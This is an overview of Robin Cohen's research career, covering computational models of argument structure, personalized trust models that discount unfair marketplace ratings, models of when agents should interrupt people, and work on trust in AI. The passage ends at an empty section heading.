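# Robin Cohen on provably moral AI agents and trust in multiagent systems

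## Robin Cohen's career and first work on understanding arguments

Robin Cohen is a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, who has worked on artificial intelligence since the late 1970s. She first worked on programs that follow arguments, then on programs that decide which other programs to trust and how to adapt to their users. *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks* (2018), by Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, with Cohen as last author, proposed software agents that learn moral behaviour from examples, and gave conditions under which one could prove that what they learn will seldom be wrong. Work on trust led towards this proposal because the agents also learn by watching one another, and so need to estimate whose conduct is worth copying.

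Cohen earned a degree in mathematics at McGill University in 1975 and a master's at the University of Toronto in 1977, according to ScholarLink's *Dr. Robin Cohen*, and finished a doctorate at Toronto in 1983. According to the University of Waterloo, she started there as a research assistant professor in 1984, became a full professor in 1998, and served two terms as an associate dean. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association (CAIAC) gave her its lifetime achievement award in 2018 and counted more than 235 refereed publications in its citation, *Dr. Robin Cohen*. CS-Can | Info-Can, the national society for computer science, chose her for its 2022 Lifetime Achievement Award, which the University of Waterloo announced in May 2023 in *Robin Cohen receives 2022 Lifetime Achievement Award in Computer Science* (2023).

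Cohen's research subjects have changed a good deal over those forty years. Gordon McCalla of the University of Saskatchewan, who supported the 2018 nomination, wrote in a comment the University of Waterloo published with the award that each new area was "often a natural outgrowth of her previous research". Two of the theses her students finished in 2025 and 2026 concern medical images. Kathryn Carbone wrote on linking parts of an image to named entities, and Mahmoud Khalaf on dividing images into regions, with explanations, to support medical decisions. Two others apply the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, to social media. Liam Hebert's doctoral thesis brings wider context into the analysis, and Olha Wloch's master's thesis adapts the transformer to the connections in an online network.

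Much of Cohen's work since the 1990s concerns agents. An agent is a program that makes decisions and acts for a person or for itself, such as a program that looks for a second-hand bicycle under a set price and buys it. A multiagent system is a setting in which several agents, and sometimes people, interact, such as an online marketplace where many buying programs deal with many sellers. An agent in that marketplace needs a trust model, a method for estimating how reliable another agent is. A simple trust model would count how many of a seller's past parcels arrived as described. In the University of Waterloo's *Research Interests*, Cohen describes work with Jie Zhang on a harder case, in which buying agents also take advice from other buying agents.

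A user model is what a system records or infers about a person in order to adapt to them. For example, a film service might record that a subscriber abandons every horror film after ten minutes, and stop suggesting horror films. Cohen was a founding member of the user modelling research community in the mid-1980s, according to *Robin Cohen*, the award citation from CS-Can | Info-Can.

### The problem of following an argument

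Cohen's earlier doctoral research dealt with people talking to a computer. CAIAC describes the thesis as one of the first to join computational linguistics with pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond the literal sense of their words. Cohen presented a preliminary design in 1980, while still at Toronto. The main journal account of the model, *Analyzing the Structure of Argumentative Discourse* (Cohen, 1987), appeared in *Computational Linguistics*.

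The model covers one-way arguments, in which a single speaker tries to convince a hearer of a point of view without interruption. This restriction is useful because a program can expect that each sentence should support the overall point, whereas a news report need not defend an opinion and a conversation may wander. The speaker also has a reason to be clear, since a hearer who cannot follow the argument will stay unconvinced. Cohen based rules on this reasoning. If the speaker wants the hearer to recover the argument's structure, the hearer may assume an orderly presentation and need not consider every possible one.

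Earlier programs were only partly useful. Gerald DeJong's FRUMP, which skimmed newspaper stories, relied on scripts, which are outlines of typical events that the programmer wrote beforehand. It could not handle editorials because they put their material together in new ways. Jaime Carbonell's POLITICS could process opinionated text, but Carbonell supplied the ideology in advance, as a set of goals. Cohen wanted a program that would work out the speaker's opinion from the argument alone.

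### Trees, orders and clue words

Cohen models an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the statements that directly support it one level down, and any statements that support those lower still. A statement in the middle of the tree is therefore both evidence for the one above it and a claim supported by the ones below.

A speaker has to deliver this tree one sentence at a time. Pre-order puts each claim before its evidence, post-order puts it after, and a hybrid order lets the speaker choose between the two for each part of the argument. Because the hearer does not know the order in advance, even very short arguments are ambiguous while they are under way. One of Cohen's examples from 1980 opens with the complaint that there is too much crime in the city. The hearer might reasonably expect crime figures to follow, which would make the complaint a claim. But the next sentence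 is a call for more police, and the complaint is evidence for it.

A program could test every statement against every other. An argument of twenty statements contains 190 pairs, and because either member of a pair might support the other, the program would need 380 tests, each of which may take a lot of reasoning. Orderly presentation reduces this number, because once a speaker has moved on from one part of the argument, the hearer does not expect further evidence for it. The program therefore needs to compare each new statement only with the most recent statement, the claims above that one in the tree, and earlier pieces that do not yet have a claim above them.

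Clue words, the connecting words and phrases that speakers use to mark an argument's structure, further reduce the work of analyzing it. "Therefore" signals that an earlier statement supports the next one, while "for example" and "in particular" introduce support for an earlier statement. "In the first place" introduces the first of several parallel statements under one claim, and "in conclusion" sums up several earlier statements. Cohen (1987), in *Interpreting Clues in Conjunction with Processing Restrictions in Arguments and Discourse*, combined a classification of such words with the basic procedure for building the tree. Each kind of clue sets a default position in the tree for the statement that contains it. The procedure can still produce an analysis without clues, but they allow it to detect an incoherent argument.

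Cohen's 1980 design also used weaker hints. A statistic or an appeal to a named authority is more likely to be evidence than a claim, on the reasoning that people dispute claims but tend not to dispute figures. A change of topic often marks a new claim. Statements close together are more likely to belong together than statements far apart. Because none of these hints is conclusive, the design used them to raise or lower the rating of each possible interpretation, and it revised the ratings of earlier statements whenever a new statement arrived.

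### Judging whether one statement supports another

All of this depends on determining whether one statement is evidence for another. Cohen gave that job to a separate component, the evidence oracle. In computer science, an "oracle" is a part of a system that supplies answers to other parts without revealing how it reaches them. The procedure that builds the tree picks a pair of statements, consults the oracle, and acts on its yes or no answer.

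The 1980 design shows how such a component might work. It used a set of frames, or templates with slots, one for each common rule of inference. The best known rule is modus ponens, which lets one conclude "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Cohen defined one statement as evidence for another if both fit the same frame, with the first in a premise slot and the second in the conclusion slot.

People rarely spell out a whole inference, so the program has to supply what is missing. Cohen took this observation from the linguist Jerrold Sadock, who called the truncated form modus brevis. For example, someone who says that Peter is a good musician and adds that he has produced 50 songs this year has left out the premise that prolific musicians are good ones. The program must construct that premise before the frame will fit, and it should also keep track of how much it had to construct. It takes one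 short step to get from "railroads deliver goods across state lines" to the claim that they operate on a national scale, but several uncertain steps to get from "railroads serve more than local needs" to the existence of a national railroad system, so the design gives the second inference a lower rating.

Two of the six frames in the 1980 design represent bad logic. In Cohen's example, a speaker says that Carter, then the US president, refuses to appear on television whenever the stock market crashes, and concludes from his refusal that the market must have crashed. This is the fallacy of asserting the consequent, since Carter might have stayed away for some other reason. A program with only valid rules would find no connection between the sentences and miss what the speaker meant. Cohen's design tries the valid frames first and uses their faulty counterparts if those fail. It aims to identify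 which claims the speaker thinks support which others, whether or not the hearer agrees.

### A four-sentence argument

Take this short argument, made up for the purpose:

1. The number 9 bus is unreliable.
2. It ran late on 12 of the last 20 weekdays.
3. Most of the hospital's night staff come to work on it.
4. Therefore the hospital should run its own shuttle.

The program reads the complaint about the bus first, so it has no earlier statement to compare it with. The complaint could be a claim that later statements support, or it could be evidence for a later claim, and the program keeps both possibilities open.

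The program next consults the oracle about whether being late on 12 days out of 20 supports the claim that the bus is unreliable. It does, given the unstated premise that a bus that is late on most days is unreliable, which is short and easy to supply. The lateness figure is also a statistic, which counts in favour of treating it as evidence. The program places the figure under the complaint, and the complaint's rating as a claim goes up.

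The sentence about night staff doesn't support either of the statements before it, since nurses riding the bus is no reason to think the bus ran late or is unreliable. Because it is also about the bus, it will probably turn out to be connected to them, perhaps as a second piece of evidence for a claim still to come.

Then "therefore" arrives. The clue sets the default: some earlier statement supports the shuttle. The program can skip the tests in the opposite direction and look for pieces that still lack a claim over them. There are two, the sentence about staff and the complaint about the bus, and both go under the new claim. The lateness figure stays where it was. The finished tree looks like this:

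- The hospital should run its own shuttle.
  - The number 9 bus is unreliable.
    - It ran late on 12 of the last 20 weekdays.
  - Most of the hospital's night staff come to work on it.

The speaker has used a hybrid order, stating the complaint before its evidence and the claim about the shuttle after its evidence. The program could build the same tree without "therefore", but it would need more tests. If the fourth sentence had been "Therefore the hospital should repaint its lobby", the program would look for support because of the clue word, the oracle would find none, and the program could flag the argument as incoherent.

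One step in this example is harder than it looks because the two reasons justify a shuttle only when combined. Staff would not need a shuttle if the bus they rode were punctual, and the hospital would have no reason to act on an unreliable bus that none of its employees used. A component that judges one pair of statements at a time has to get the other reason from the rest of the argument or from general knowledge about hospitals and buses.

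### What the oracle had to know, and what came after

Most of the difficulty lies in general knowledge. To judge the bus argument, the oracle needs knowledge of punctuality, shift work and what employers can reasonably do, and other arguments would require different knowledge. It also needs information about the speaker's beliefs, because the speaker may rely on a premise that the hearer rejects. Cohen's 1980 design also assumed that another program had already turned each sentence into a clear statement of its content. Leaving these tasks to other components made the problem of structure tractable, but the tree can be no better than the oracle's answers.

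The early evidence for the design is modest. Cohen worked out the rules by examining many arguments by hand, a good number of them from a 1917 rhetoric textbook, and found that the rules seemed to work well. She gave no numerical ratings and did not present the rules as the best possible. Her students worked on some of the missing parts. Mark Young designed and implemented an evidence oracle for a master's thesis in 1987, and David Hsu's 1989 thesis dealt with clues of re-direction, which are phrases a speaker uses to send the hearer back to an earlier part of the argument.

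Other researchers drew on Cohen's work on the structure of arguments. CAIAC credits the publications from the thesis with influencing Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner, whose theory of discourse divides a text into segments by the purpose each one serves. Diane Litman and Julia Hirschberg, who cited Cohen's work on clue words, studied a question that a default interpretation leaves open, namely whether a word such as "now" marks a turn in the argument or only means the present time. Kenji Ono, Kazuo Sumita and Seiji Miike cited Cohen's 1987 article in work on producing abstracts automatically, which uses the relations between sentences to help decide which ones to keep.

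Peter Potash, Alexey Romanov and Anna Rumshisky cite the same article in their work on argument mining, the automatic extraction of claims and evidence from text. They trained a neural network on arguments annotated by people, so that it learned to label the parts and link each one to the part it supports. The citation is weak evidence of Cohen's influence, and a network of this kind draws little on frames and rules of inference. But it performs the same task as Cohen's model, including linking evidence to claims, and learns from training examples the judgement that Cohen assigned to an oracle.

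In the 1980 design, Cohen chose to postpone the question of credibility, which is how a hearer who has understood an argument decides whether to believe it. She also set aside the possibility that the speaker is deliberately deceiving the hearer. She returned to both problems in her research on electronic marketplaces, where a buying agent has to decide how much to trust other agents' ratings when some of those agents lie.

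## Deciding whose ratings to believe

Dishonest buyers can push a seller's ratings up or down. Researchers call it ballot stuffing when the seller's friends inflate the ratings, and bad-mouthing when a competitor's friends file false complaints. Zhang and Cohen, in *A Personalized Approach to Address Unfair Ratings in Multiagent Reputation Systems*, cite a case on eBay in which three men rated one another highly and later sold a fake painting for a very high price.

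Cohen's earlier trust model, published with Thomas Tran in 2004, avoided this problem by using no ratings from other buyers. *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings* (Zhang, 2011) describes how the buying agent compared the value of the goods after each purchase with the value it had expected, and raised or lowered its trust in the seller accordingly. Tran and Cohen wrote the formulas so that trust was hard to gain and easy to lose. The agent ruled out any seller whose score fell below a threshold and bought from whichever remaining seller promised the best value. A new buyer, however, had no purchases to learn from. A 2005 extension by Regan, Tran and Cohen let buyers share what they knew about sellers, but it gave equal weight to every advisor the buyer had accepted as trustworthy.

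Jie Zhang, then Cohen's doctoral student, worked with her on a model that gives each advisor its own weight. An advisor is any buyer that shares its ratings, honestly or not. *Evaluating the trustworthiness of advice about seller agents in e-marketplaces* (Zhang and Cohen, 2008) describes the model in full.

### Private and public reputation

Every rating in the model is either 1, for a satisfactory seller, or 0. A central server stores them all. The buyer judges an advisor by checking how often they agreed on the sellers both have rated.

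Sellers can change, so a good rating in March and a bad one in June may both be honest. The model therefore divides time into short windows, such as one day, and compares two ratings only if they fall in the same window. It pairs the buyer's latest rating in the window with the advisor's closest earlier one, so an advisor that files a hundred ratings of one seller in a day contributes only one pair.

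The advisor's private reputation, which is specific to this buyer, is

private reputation = (agreements + 1) / (pairs + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from the beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about the probability of a yes-or-no event. In effect, the buyer starts with one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement. An advisor with no pairs scores 0.5, and a single agreement raises the score to 0.67 rather than 1.

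Buyers in a large marketplace may have few sellers in common, so the model also uses a public reputation, which is the same for every buyer. The server compares each of the advisor's ratings with the majority of recent ratings of the same seller, and calculates

public reputation = (ratings that match the majority + 1) / (all ratings + 2)

### How much experience is enough

The buyer should rely on private reputation once it has enough pairs to estimate it well. Two choices determine how many pairs are enough: the largest error the buyer will accept, ε, and the confidence it wants that the error is no larger than that, γ. By the Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, an estimate from N independent pairs misses the true rate of agreement by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to 1 − γ and solving for N gives the number of pairs needed:

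N = −(1/2ε²) ln((1 − γ)/2)

The weight on private reputation, w, is the number of pairs the buyer has divided by N, up to a maximum of 1. The buyer's trust in the advisor is then

trust = w × private reputation + (1 − w) × public reputation

Zhang and Cohen work through an example with three advisors. Each advisor has given 25 ratings, one for each of the same five sellers in each of five time windows. The buyer has given 15 ratings, all of them 1, and each forms a pair with a rating from each advisor. The first advisor is honest and agrees with the buyer all 15 times, the second agrees 8 times, and the third is a liar that never agrees. Their private reputations are 16/17, 9/17 and 1/17, or about 0.94, 0.53 and 0.06.

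All five sellers are in fact good, and most ratings in the marketplace are honest, so the public reputations are similar, at 0.96, 0.48 and 0.04. With γ at 0.8 and ε at 0.2, the buyer needs 29 pairs but has only 15, so w is 0.52 and its trust in the three advisors is 0.95, 0.51 and 0.05. The choice of ε hardly matters here because the two kinds of reputation are so similar.

The buyer then uses these trust values to discount what the advisors report about a new seller. If an advisor with trust T has given the seller p positive and n negative ratings in a window, the buyer counts the positive ones as

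2Tp / ((1 − T)(p + n) + 2)

and the negative ones by the same formula, with n in place of p at the top. One rating from the honest advisor counts as 0.93 of a rating, and one from the second advisor as 0.41. The formula also limits the effect of sheer volume. An advisor with a trust value of 0.5 can never add more than the equivalent of two ratings in a window, however many it files.

Suppose the honest advisor rated the new seller 1 in the two oldest windows and 0 in the three latest, while the second advisor rated it 1 every time. If the buyer weights both advisors equally and older ratings slightly less, the seller scores 0.64. Discounting lowers this to 0.53, which is closer to the truth because the seller in this example is reliable a little less than half the time. If the buyer has its own experience with the seller, it combines that with the advisors' reports the same way it combines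 private and public reputation.

### When most raters lie

Zhang and Cohen then change the example so that most ratings in the marketplace are lies. The honest advisor still agrees with the buyer all 15 times, but it now disagrees with the majority, so its public reputation drops to 0.04 and the liar's rises to 0.96. The result depends on how much error the buyer accepts.

| Accepted error (ε) | Pairs needed | Weight on private reputation | Trust in the honest advisor | Trust in the liar |
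|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 0.13 | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.508 | 0.492 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 0.79 | 0.751 | 0.249 |

Zhang and Cohen present these figures as a sign of robustness, because the model can shift its weight to the buyer's own experience when the majority is wrong. But the model does not detect that the majority is wrong, since the weight depends only on how many pairs the buyer has and how much error it accepts. A cautious buyer, with ε at 0.1, trusts the liar more than five times as much as the honest advisor. At 0.2, the buyer trusts them almost equally. It clearly favors the honest advisor only at 0.25, where it accepts a rough estimate and so treats 15 pairs as nearly enough.

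A buyer can't tell in advance which ε it needs. A high ε helps when most raters lie, but when most are honest, it makes the buyer rely on a small sample and neglect good public information. Gaining more experience is safer than raising ε. At an ε of 0.1, if the public reputations stayed the same, the buyer would need 57 pairs before it trusted the honest advisor more than the liar. A newcomer with no pairs would rely on public reputation alone and give the liar a trust value of 0.96.

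The simulations in the same paper mostly test very experienced buyers. The main one had 100 sellers, 80 advisors and one buyer. Zhang and Cohen compared the full model with a version that used public reputation alone. When 30% of the advisors were dishonest, both versions gave an advisor less trust the more it lied. When 60% were dishonest, this was still true of the full model, but in the public-only version trust began to rise once more than 60% of the dishonest advisors' ratings were unfair. As a result, the buyer using public reputation alone gave higher scores to sellers that cheated more often.

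In this simulation the buyer and each advisor had rated 80 of the 100 sellers, so any two of them had at least 60 in common, enough for the model to put full weight on private reputation when ε is 0.15 or 0.2. The result therefore supports the model for an established buyer facing a dishonest majority, which is an easier case than a newcomer's. In a smaller test, a buyer that had rated only 10 sellers also trusted an advisor less when it lied more, but that test had no dishonest majority.

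### Comparisons with other trust models

Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen tested the model against two well-known alternatives in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*. The beta reputation system (BRS) throws out ratings that differ too much from the overall score. TRAVOS judges an advisor by how the buyer's own purchases turned out after similar advice. The simulated marketplace ran for 60 days with 90 buyers and six sellers, and the share of dishonest buyers ranged from 20% to 80%.

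The Zhang and Cohen model was best at identifying dishonest buyers at every level, and TRAVOS came second. BRS did little better than chance when half the buyers lied. The honest and dishonest ratings of a good seller then average about 0.5, far from what either group reports, so BRS rejects both. TRAVOS did badly in the first ten days, before buyers had much experience, and when sellers changed their behaviour during the test.

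The model would probably perform less well in practice than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight on private reputation that gave the best performance, although they did the same for one of TRAVOS's settings. Even so, the model did worse when 40% of buyers were dishonest, because it was still using public reputation. Above 50% it used only private reputation. A real buyer would not know the share of liars, and so could not adjust the weight to match. Zhang acknowledges that buyers with little experience may not achieve the best performance, and leaves how to learn the right weight to future work.

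The liars in these tests were also fairly simple, since they lied consistently and did not adapt or work together. Reid Kerr, who worked with Cohen on weaknesses in trust models, argued in a talk for the University of Waterloo's *AI seminar* (2008) that researchers often test such systems against agents that cheat at random and seldom against a motivated attacker. In experiments published in 2009, Kerr and Cohen found that sellers who planned their cheating could profit despite the trust systems meant to stop them. They then built a testbed for comparing trust models, according to the University of Waterloo, and later worked on detecting collusion by looking for groups of agents that help one another and avoid harming one another.

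### Rewarding honest raters

Another approach is to reward buyers for honest ratings so that fewer of them lie. Buyers otherwise have little reason to rate sellers, because rating takes effort and praising a good seller attracts other buyers who compete for its goods. Some researchers have proposed paying buyers whose ratings match those of others, but this pays liars if most buyers lie. In *Towards More Effective E-Marketplaces*, Zhang and Cohen propose that sellers reward honest buyers with better offers.

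For each buyer, the central server keeps a list of the advisors that buyer trusts most. A seller can count how many of these lists a buyer appears on. If the buyer is on many lists, its opinion will reach many others, so the seller has a reason to please it with a lower price or better quality. The seller gives up some profit on this sale in the hope of more sales later. A buyer can get on many lists by rating sellers honestly, which should bring it better offers.

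In one example, six buyers want the same product. The two that appear on the most lists are offered a three-year warranty and one-day delivery at a price of 3. The two on the fewest are offered a one-year warranty and delivery in a week at a price of 5, which is more than the product is worth to them. An honest newcomer therefore gets the same poor offer as a known liar.

Zhang and Cohen simulated the scheme for 20 days with 10 sellers and 100 buyers, half of which gave some unfair ratings. After about two weeks, the buyers that lied less appeared on more lists. They also earned more, though the difference was fairly small. Sellers that rewarded well-regarded buyers earned more than sellers that charged everyone the same price. But buyers that bought more, and therefore gave more ratings, also appeared on more lists, so the scheme rewarded activity as well as honesty.

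*Promoting Honesty in Electronic Marketplaces* (Zhang, 2009) adds a proof that the scheme promotes honest ratings from buyers and honest delivery from sellers. Collusion is a harder problem, because dishonest buyers could put one another on their lists. Zhang and Cohen suggest that a seller could start from buyers that have rated it fairly and search outwards through the advisors those buyers trust. They left tests against collusion to future work.

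### When the majority has different tastes

An advisor can disagree with a buyer without lying. Private reputation measures only agreement with the buyer, so a liar and an honest advisor with different tastes can score the same. This does no harm when the buyer wants a seller it will like, since neither advisor is much help. Public reputation is more of a problem because it lowers the scores of all advisors who hold a minority view, including those a buyer with the same view would find most useful.

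Cohen returned to this problem in 2018 in *Revisiting Public Reputation Calculation in a Personalized Trust Model*, written with Wang and Hu. The paper describes a market with one seller of cheap goods and one of high-quality goods. Three advisors prefer quality and two prefer low prices, and each has rated both sellers 64 times. Under the 2008 model, a new buyer who wants cheap goods makes 54 bad purchases before ranking the cheap seller higher.

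The revised model first sorts the advisors into groups with similar opinions. Each group starts with a probability of being right equal to its share of the advisors, here 0.6 and 0.4. The model picks a group at random according to these probabilities and calculates public reputation from the majority within that group rather than the majority of all advisors. If the buyer then makes a bad purchase, the model cuts that group's probability by about a quarter. Over 600 runs, the average number of bad purchases fell from 54 to 8.1.

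But the change hurts buyers who share the majority's taste. The 2008 model would have given them the right ranking from the start, while in the same market the revised model gives them about seven wrong rankings during their first 54 purchases. Whether the change helps overall depends on how many newcomers hold minority views and how costly a bad purchase is.

The first version of the revised model also worked poorly with less predictable sellers. When each seller pleased its usual customers only 80% of the time, trust in the advisors fluctuated. Cohen and colleagues fixed this by always using the most probable group, raising a group's probability after a good purchase, and making smaller adjustments as the buyer came to rely on its own experience. With these sellers, the new version led to fewer bad purchases than the 2008 model, which averaged 80. It also led a new buyer to the right seller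 quickly in a larger simulation, where 60 other buyers kept trading and updating their ratings.

### From sellers to sources of information

The same methods can apply to people and websites that supply information. In *A Comprehensive Approach for Sharing Semantic Web Trust Ratings*, Zhang and Cohen (2007) used private and public reputation to judge ratings of information sources on the Semantic Web, a project to make web content readable by programs. More recently, Cohen has applied trust models to misinformation on social networks.

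Misinformation is harder to deal with than a bad seller because users often can't check it. A buyer finds out whether the parcel arrived, but someone who reads a false claim about a medicine may never learn that it was false. When users can't check claims, private reputation would measure how often another person shares the user's beliefs, and public reputation how often that person shares the majority's, so neither is a good test of whether the person's claims are true.

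Cohen and Noel Sardana addressed part of this problem with a model for choosing which messages to show a user. They added a measure of credibility so that the model would not rely only on how similar two users are. This was meant to cope with what they call folklore, the mistaken beliefs that an ignorant majority may spread.

Cohen and Alex Parmentier studied how to combine trust models based on social network data, so that a system could work out which peers' advice a user should trust. They also looked at ways to tailor these models to each user. Tailoring makes sense when tastes differ or a user is especially averse to risk. On questions of fact, however, a system that learns whom a user tends to agree with could direct that user towards people with the same false beliefs.

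## Agents that ask, teach and explain

Adapting to people also matters when an agent works alongside them and sometimes needs their help. The agent should ask often enough to prevent avoidable mistakes, but not so often that it becomes a nuisance. During the 2000s three of Cohen's students studied when an agent should interrupt someone. Michael Fleming started with one agent and one user, Michael Cheng extended the model to many agents and people, and Hyunggu Jung adapted it to hospital emergency rooms. *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother* (Cohen, Jung and colleagues, 2011) brought the three stages together.

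### One agent and one user

Fleming studied mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the program can take the lead in solving a problem. In *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*, Jung (2010) sets out Fleming's rule that the agent should ask a question only if the expected gain exceeds the cost.

To estimate the gain, the agent first works out how well it would do without asking. For each action it could take, it multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and notes the best total. It then does the same for each answer the user might give. Since the user may not answer at all, the gain also depends on P, the probability of a reply:

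gain = P × (expected value with an answer − expected value without one)

A question is therefore worth nothing if no answer would change what the agent does.

The cost is a weighted sum of the time the question takes and the bother cost, which is the estimated burden on the person of being interrupted. Fleming's estimate of bother depends on the person's willingness to help and on recent interruptions. Each question has a difficulty score, which shrinks by a constant factor, β, with every unit of time that passes. The sum of these scores, including the question under consideration, is the bother so far, B. With willingness, w, on a scale from 0 to 10, the formula is

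bother cost = (10 − w) + (1 − α^B) / (1 − α), where α = 1.26 − 0.05w

The first part is the burden of disturbing the person at all, and the second part grows with each interruption. Each further question adds more than the one before if the person is unwilling (α above 1) and less if the person is willing (α below 1).

In one of Jung's examples, an agent has to find a route for a fire brigade after an earthquake. The direct route crosses a bridge that may have collapsed, and the other route is a detour. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the bridge has a 60% chance of standing. The direct route is worth 100 if it stands and 20 if it has collapsed, while the detour is always worth 60. Without asking, the agent would take the direct route, which is worth 68 on average. If a dispatcher could tell it whether the bridge is standing, it would always choose the better route, and the average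 would rise to 84. With a 75% chance of a reply, the average gain from asking is 0.75 × (84 − 68), or 12.

Suppose also that the penalty for the delay is 3, that the question has a difficulty of 3, and that the agent asked the dispatcher another question of the same difficulty five minutes ago. If β is 0.9 per minute, the earlier question now counts as 1.77, and B is 4.77.

| | Willing dispatcher (w = 8) | Unwilling dispatcher (w = 2) |
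|---|---|---|
| Cost of disturbing the person at all | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Cost from interruptions | 3.66 | 6.44 |
| Delay | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Total cost | 8.66 | 17.44 |
| Gain from asking | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Decision | Ask | Take the direct route |

The formula has a drawback when applied to helpful people. When α is below 1, the second part can never exceed 1 / (1 − α), which is 7.14 for the willing dispatcher, so the bother cost stays below 9.14 however many questions the agent has asked. If each new question were worth 13, the agent would never stop asking.

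### Several people to ask

In a team, an agent also has to choose whom to ask. Cheng's model is an example of adjustable autonomy, in which an agent shifts decisions between itself, other agents and people depending on the situation. The model built on Electric Elves, a project by Milind Tambe and colleagues at the University of Southern California, in which an agent plans a sequence of people to approach. For example, an agent that has to reschedule a meeting because Ed, the presenter, has cancelled might first ask Bob, the team leader, to choose a time. If Bob does not reply soon enough, it might ask Ed, and then choose a time itself if neither replies.

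Electric Elves allowed only full transfers of control, in which the agent hands over the whole decision. Cheng added partial transfers, in which the agent asks for information and then reconsiders. In the meeting example, the agent could ask Bob whether an early date matters more than the presenter's convenience. If Bob prefers an early date, the agent can pick one itself. If he puts convenience first, Ed is the better judge, so the agent asks Ed to decide. If Bob doesn't know or doesn't reply, the agent makes the best choice it can.

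A plan like this can end in several ways. For each ending, the agent takes the expected quality of the decision, subtracts the cost of waiting and the bother cost, and multiplies the result by the probability of that ending. The plan's value is the sum of these products, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest value.

Cheng's estimate of bother also depends on what the person is doing. Its starting value is the difficulty of the request multiplied by one number for attention and another for unwillingness. Cheng suggests 5 for an easy request and 20 for a hard one, 0.75 for a relaxed person and 1.25 for a busy one, and 0.5 for a willing person and 2 for an unwilling one. An easy question to someone relaxed and willing then scores about 1.9, and a hard one to someone busy and unwilling scores 50. Recent interruptions raise the estimate, especially for unwilling people. These values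 are reasonable guesses, and a working system would need to estimate them from people's behaviour.

When several agents can question the same people, no agent has information about how often the others have interrupted someone. Ten agents could each send Bob one easy question in the same minute, and each would estimate his bother cost as low. Cheng's solution gives each person a proxy agent that handles requests for that person. Before asking Bob something, an agent sends his proxy its estimate of his bother cost. If the estimate is far off, the proxy returns a better one, and the agent can then decide to ask someone else. Using proxies increases the number of messages between agents.

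### Finding a doctor in an emergency

Jung adapted Cheng's model to emergency rooms, where patients get worse while the agent waits for replies. The agent asks doctors only whether they can look after the current patient. If a doctor agrees, the agent assigns them the patient. If a doctor does not reply, it asks the next one on its list. If a doctor refuses, or nobody on the list replies, it makes a new list from current information, since a doctor who was busy earlier may now be free. The agent chooses a list by scoring every possible order of the doctors, which means 24 orders for four doctors and 720 for six.

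The model also includes each doctor's experience with the patient's problem and how critical the patient's condition is. Jung calculates unwillingness by adding a number for lack of expertise to the number for attention, so a relaxed specialist counts as willing and a busy doctor from another field as unwilling. Jung assumes that a willing doctor will agree 60% of the time and an unwilling one 20%. If the patient's condition is highly critical, the expected quality of an expert's decision rises by 10% and that of a doctor with little expertise falls by 10%. If criticality is low, expertise does not affect expected quality.

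Jung works through three cases involving a heart patient. In one, the patient has a high criticality score of 90, and the agent first asks a relaxed specialist who has treated 100 heart patients. In another, that specialist is busy, and the agent starts with a relaxed doctor who has treated seven heart patients. In the last, the patient's score is only 9 and both doctors are busy, so the agent starts with a relaxed neurology specialist who has treated two heart patients.

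In the case of the busy specialist, the best list that starts with the less experienced doctor scores 110.0, and the best one that starts with the specialist scores 108.6. These scores are so close that a small change to the hand-picked numbers could reverse the order in which the agent calls doctors to a critically ill patient.

Jung tested the model in a simulation with five patients and either four or six doctors. The patients' criticality scores started between 63 and 90 and rose by 5% per time unit, or by 10% once they reached 80. If a patient's score passed 100 before a doctor took the case, Jung called them a "problem patient", having first planned to use "dead patient". Jung ran each version of the simulation 100 times.

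The full model produced fewer problem patients than versions that left out bother cost, did not make new lists, or did not adjust for expertise. Making new lists reduced the most common result from five problem patients to four, so most of the patients usually still became problem patients under the full model. The settings made this likely, because the agent waited five time units for a doctor who did not reply, while the most critical patient passed 100 after two units and the next after three.

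Jung and Cohen (2010), in *A model for reasoning about interaction with users*, credit reasoning about bother with "valuable improvements" in their simulation. The evidence is limited. Jung's thesis compares the versions by the shapes of their curves on a graph, without a statistical test. The simulated doctors also replied with the same probabilities that the agent used for planning, so the agent could predict them better than it could predict real doctors. Doctors with a high bother cost are also more likely to refuse, so some of the benefit may come from avoiding refusals. The simulation did not measure whether doctors were disturbed less.

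For future work, Jung suggested running a study with medical staff and using sensors to show whether a doctor is busy. The model is also limited to one patient at a time, although several patients may need the same doctor. Later theses on this kind of problem, listed on the University of Waterloo's *Robin Cohen* page, include John Doucette's 2012 master's thesis on allocating resources in emergency medicine.

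### Learning from similar people

John Champaign, another of Cohen's students, wrote his 2012 doctoral thesis on peer-based tutoring systems, which use the experience of other learners to decide what to show a student next. A 2015 paper by Champaign, Cohen and Disney Yan Lam, included in Webis' publication list *Robin Cohen*, applies a similar idea to health care. It proposes selecting web material for patients and caregivers by modelling how much similar people learned from it. For example, a parent whose child has just been diagnosed with diabetes might see the video that taught other parents in the same position the most.

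With this approach, a system can measure learning with a short test before and after the video, so it does not have to rely on what people like or believe, as the trust models for social networks do. But the system still has to decide which people are similar in ways that affect learning.

According to the University of Waterloo, Cohen and Michael Cormier used computer vision to improve how web pages appear to people with assistive needs, and she and Karyn Moffatt of McGill University have studied how older adults use social networks.

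### Trust in AI

Cohen's earlier work dealt with trust between programs, but more recently she has also asked how people come to trust AI. *Trusted AI and the Contribution of Trust Modeling in Multiagent Systems* (Cohen, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2019) connects this question to her earlier field. Cohen writes in her research description that she wants users to be "more at ease" with AI, and suggests making systems more transparent and letting people compare competing ones. She also teaches a graduate course on technological solutions to the social problems of computers, and lists ethics for AI among her interests.

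People can feel at ease with a system without having good reason to trust it. Comparing error rates would help them trust the more reliable system, but a friendly manner could make them comfortable with a bad one. Transparency could have either effect, depending on whether it helps people notice mistakes.

### Explanations fitted to the person

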